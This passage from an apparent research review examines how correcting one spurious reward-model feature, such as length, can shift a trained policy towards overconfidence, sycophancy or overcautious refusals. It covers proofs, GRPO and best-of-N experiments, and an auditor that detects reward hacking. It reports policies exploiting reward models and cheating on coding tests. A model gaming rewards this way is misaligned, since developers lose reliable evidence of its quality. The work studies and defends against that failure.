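| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

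Here, a feature is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. By that definition, extra confidence doesn't itself make an answer worse. Any drop in quality must come from something else, such as the loss of useful details when answers get shorter. "Harmful substitution" therefore means that another spurious feature changed and quality fell, not that the change caused the drop in quality.

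Overcorrection may occur because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried useful information. To find out which, the developer can try a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. If one of these gives better responses than the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction was probably removing something useful.

The outcome can also depend on which test responses the developer used to fit the correction. For example, people and language models may reward length differently, so a correction fitted to human labels may work where one fitted to model labels fails.

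### Why test scores can't identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that look identical on the test set. In each, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, which are uncorrelated in the test responses, and the correction removes length. The developer uses the reward to train four policies that differ only in how these features are correlated in their responses before training. The table shows the effect of the correction when β = 1.

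| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test responses and all their scores are the same in every row, so any statistic calculated from them is the same, including accuracy, the correlation between reward and length, and even the correlation between reward and true quality. Adding more test responses or measuring more of their features wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on correlations in the policy's own responses.

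The proof shows that such cases can exist, but not that they are common. It also requires the test responses to come from a different source than the policy. If they came from the policy before training, a developer could estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to high-reward responses. But that estimate becomes unreliable if training favours responses the original policy rarely produces.

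Tests that only check rankings, such as accuracy on preference pairs, also can't detect changes in the scale of the rewards, which corrections often cause. Doubling every reward leaves all the rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving the drift penalty, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

Measuring the trained policies identifies the outcome almost by definition, because the outcome categories are based on how the policies differ in average quality and features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing the original and corrected rewards on at least two starting policies, using best-of-N or a short training run. Developers should track length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

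This solution assumes that rewards and features are bounded and that no feature is an exact combination of the others. It also assumes that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed, which is doubtful for something like exclamation marks, since a two-word answer has little room for them. The analysis covers single replies rather than conversations, and it assumes that training reaches the optimum. Because it compares only averages, it would miss a policy that became overconfident on some questions and equally underconfident on others.

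In practice, the hardest requirements to meet are a measure of true quality and a list of spurious features, since even length is difficult to classify as spurious or not. Developers can also check whether one bias has replaced another only among the features they measure.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Llama-based Skywork reward model from the earlier audit. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. They subtracted λ points from each response's reward for every 100 tokens it contained.

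Training ran for 600 steps with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, using four random seeds for each value. The policies then answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and gave the probability that each answer was right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The AUC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
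|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

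With the stronger penalty, the policies gave shorter responses and were more confident but less often right. Confidence and accuracy barely changed without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't responsible. MMLU accuracy held steady, which suggests the policies hadn't lost knowledge in general. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty had worked.

The loss of accuracy stands out more than the evidence for a shift towards confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 at λ = 0 to 0.43 at λ = 8, with about four fifths of the growth coming from lower accuracy and the rest from higher confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

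It's also debatable whether the experiment removed a length bias. Training without the penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because they were capped at 256 tokens. The stronger penalty made responses shorter than before training. The weaker one brought them close to their original length, but its effects on confidence and accuracy were too small to be clear with four seeds. The experiment therefore shows that a strong length penalty can do damage that common checks miss, but it is weaker evidence that removing only the undeserved part of a length preference would do the same.

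Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedges, which add length and which reward models already score lower. They didn't test whether the policies' rewards had come to depend more on confidence, or whether the policies refused or declined to answer more often. A stated probability is also different from a hedge in an ordinary answer.

The reward model had other features to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same model by Wang and colleagues, who tested 17 features while keeping response length fixed. The reward model favoured ten features that a strong language model judged undesirable, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words.

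Two other corrections, both for length, may have increased a bias towards refusals. Miao and colleagues trained three policies with a length penalty and found that quality still fell late in training, which they attributed to overcautious refusals. They supported this with examples but didn't compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy. In *Patterning in Practice*, a length correction lowered a reward model's accuracy by 44 points on one group of safety pairs. The correction had reduced the weight of training pairs in which a long, helpful response beat a short refusal, so the model came to favour refusing harmless requests.

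### Two corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on the five reward models from the audit. The first, proposed by Fein and colleagues, removes the length direction from the hidden state. The second is Huang and colleagues' version of the local regression on length described in the previous section. For each AlpacaEval request, a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses, and each reward model chose among them.

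The regression reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all the requests were pooled. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same request, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One request has answers of 100 and 200 words, each with a reward of 1. Another has answers of 500 and 600 words, each with a reward of 5. Across all four answers, the reward rises by about 0.9 points per 100 words, although length makes no difference within either request. Subtracting that trend leaves the longer answer to each request about 0.9 points below the shorter one.

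The table shows the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same request. The length-adjusted win rates compare the responses chosen after each correction with those chosen before it.

| Reward model | Original correlation | Direction removed | Regression subtracted | Win rate, direction removed (%) | Win rate, regression subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
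| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7 | 48.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

The regression made all three Skywork models prefer shorter answers and strengthened the Allen Institute model's existing preference for them. On school mathematics, however, it left all five models preferring longer solutions. Average accuracy there fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, and the Allen Institute model lost 3.6 points.

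Even the correlations within a request didn't reliably predict which correction would help. Removing the length direction brought the Allen Institute model's correlation close to zero but gave the worst win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model had the strongest preference for short answers after the regression, yet its choices improved slightly. These results are a reason to test the selected responses directly, but they aren't evidence that one bias replaced another, because the experiment didn't track confidence, sycophancy or any other untargeted feature.

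They also provide some evidence on the other side. Fein and colleagues claim that their correction reduces targeted biases without making the reward worse, including on data unlike the data used to fit it. The win rate rose for four of the five reward models, which mostly supports that claim. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this was partly a test of their own method.

### What 30 published corrections measured

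Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and concluded that none had reported enough to establish a clean success. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-N tests above. Twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough untargeted features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of policy responses.

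Some of the failures look like overcorrection. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their WebGPT training data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Other results differ between research groups. ODIN produced better policies in its developers' experiments, but when Bu and colleagues reimplemented it, the resulting policy's answers won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy's answers and lost 31%.

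The review shows that the evidence on substitution is incomplete, not that substitution occurred in all 30 works. When researchers did track another feature, it sometimes changed little. Srivastava and colleagues found that best-of-N responses selected with their reward model refused harmless requests only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those selected with an uncorrected model. But none of the 30 works measured how confident the policies' responses became, which is what changed in the length-penalty experiment.

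### Length and sycophancy

A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy if agreeing with someone takes fewer words than disagreeing. To check, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster in the sample to be at fault. A language model labelled whether each response endorsed the poster's behaviour.

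Responses that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after accounting for differences between models and posts. The models also gave yes-or-no verdicts in answer to a separate question, and siding with the poster in that verdict had no clear link to the length of the open-ended response. The link between sycophancy and length therefore depends on which measure of sycophancy one uses, and the two measures agreed on only 72% of responses.

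This is only a correlation, and the length-penalty experiment found no clear increase in sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy was already so sycophantic before training that there was little room for an increase. The test also used a different measure, which was whether a policy changes a correct factual answer when challenged.

Other evidence links sycophancy to longer responses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one policy to exploit a reward model and a classifier, called the auditor, to catch it. The auditor reads the reward model's hidden state and estimates the probability *A* that a response is good rather than exploitative. In later training, the reward becomes

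$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where γ controls how strongly suspicion lowers the reward.

Beigi and colleagues found that responses exploiting length and responses exploiting sycophancy occupied nearly the same region of the reward model's hidden states. An auditor trained to recognise one could also recognise the other, and a policy trained to exploit one exploited both more. Training a policy to cheat on coding tests also raised its sycophancy by 22.5%, though it received no reward for sycophancy.

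These results suggest that a defence against one exploit can also weaken another, which is the opposite of substitution. The difference may depend on whether length correlates positively or negatively with sycophancy. Padding, the exploit in this experiment, seems to have accompanied flattery, while in the Reddit responses the endorsements were shorter. As in the two-feature example, reducing length would then lower sycophancy in the first setting and raise it in the second. The methods also differ, since the auditor checks the hidden state for signs of exploitation, while a length penalty penalises every word, including useful ones.

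### One shared component or several?

The prompt-free part is better understood as several components that can reinforce or offset one another than as a single component. If it were a single component, weakening one of its biases should weaken the rest. The experiments by Beigi and colleagues partly support this prediction, but in the length-penalty experiment, length fell while confidence rose. A single component that pushes both in the same direction can't explain that result.

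A single bias may have several parts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes tests of twelve language models in which sycophancy separated into stable linguistic and emotional components. Correcting for flattering language might therefore leave other kinds of sycophancy intact.

Removing one component can make the prompt-free part of the reward larger. Suppose the reward's reliance is 0.5 on length and 1 on confidence, and the two have a correlation of −0.5. Together they contribute a variance of 0.25 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.75. Removing length raises this to 1, because length no longer offsets confidence.

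Removing one bias could also strengthen another outside the prompt-free part. If a length penalty led a policy to agree with users more often, it would replace a feature visible in the response alone with one that depends on the prompt. A developer who measured only the prompt-free part would then see an improvement, even if the policy exploited the reward model as much as before.
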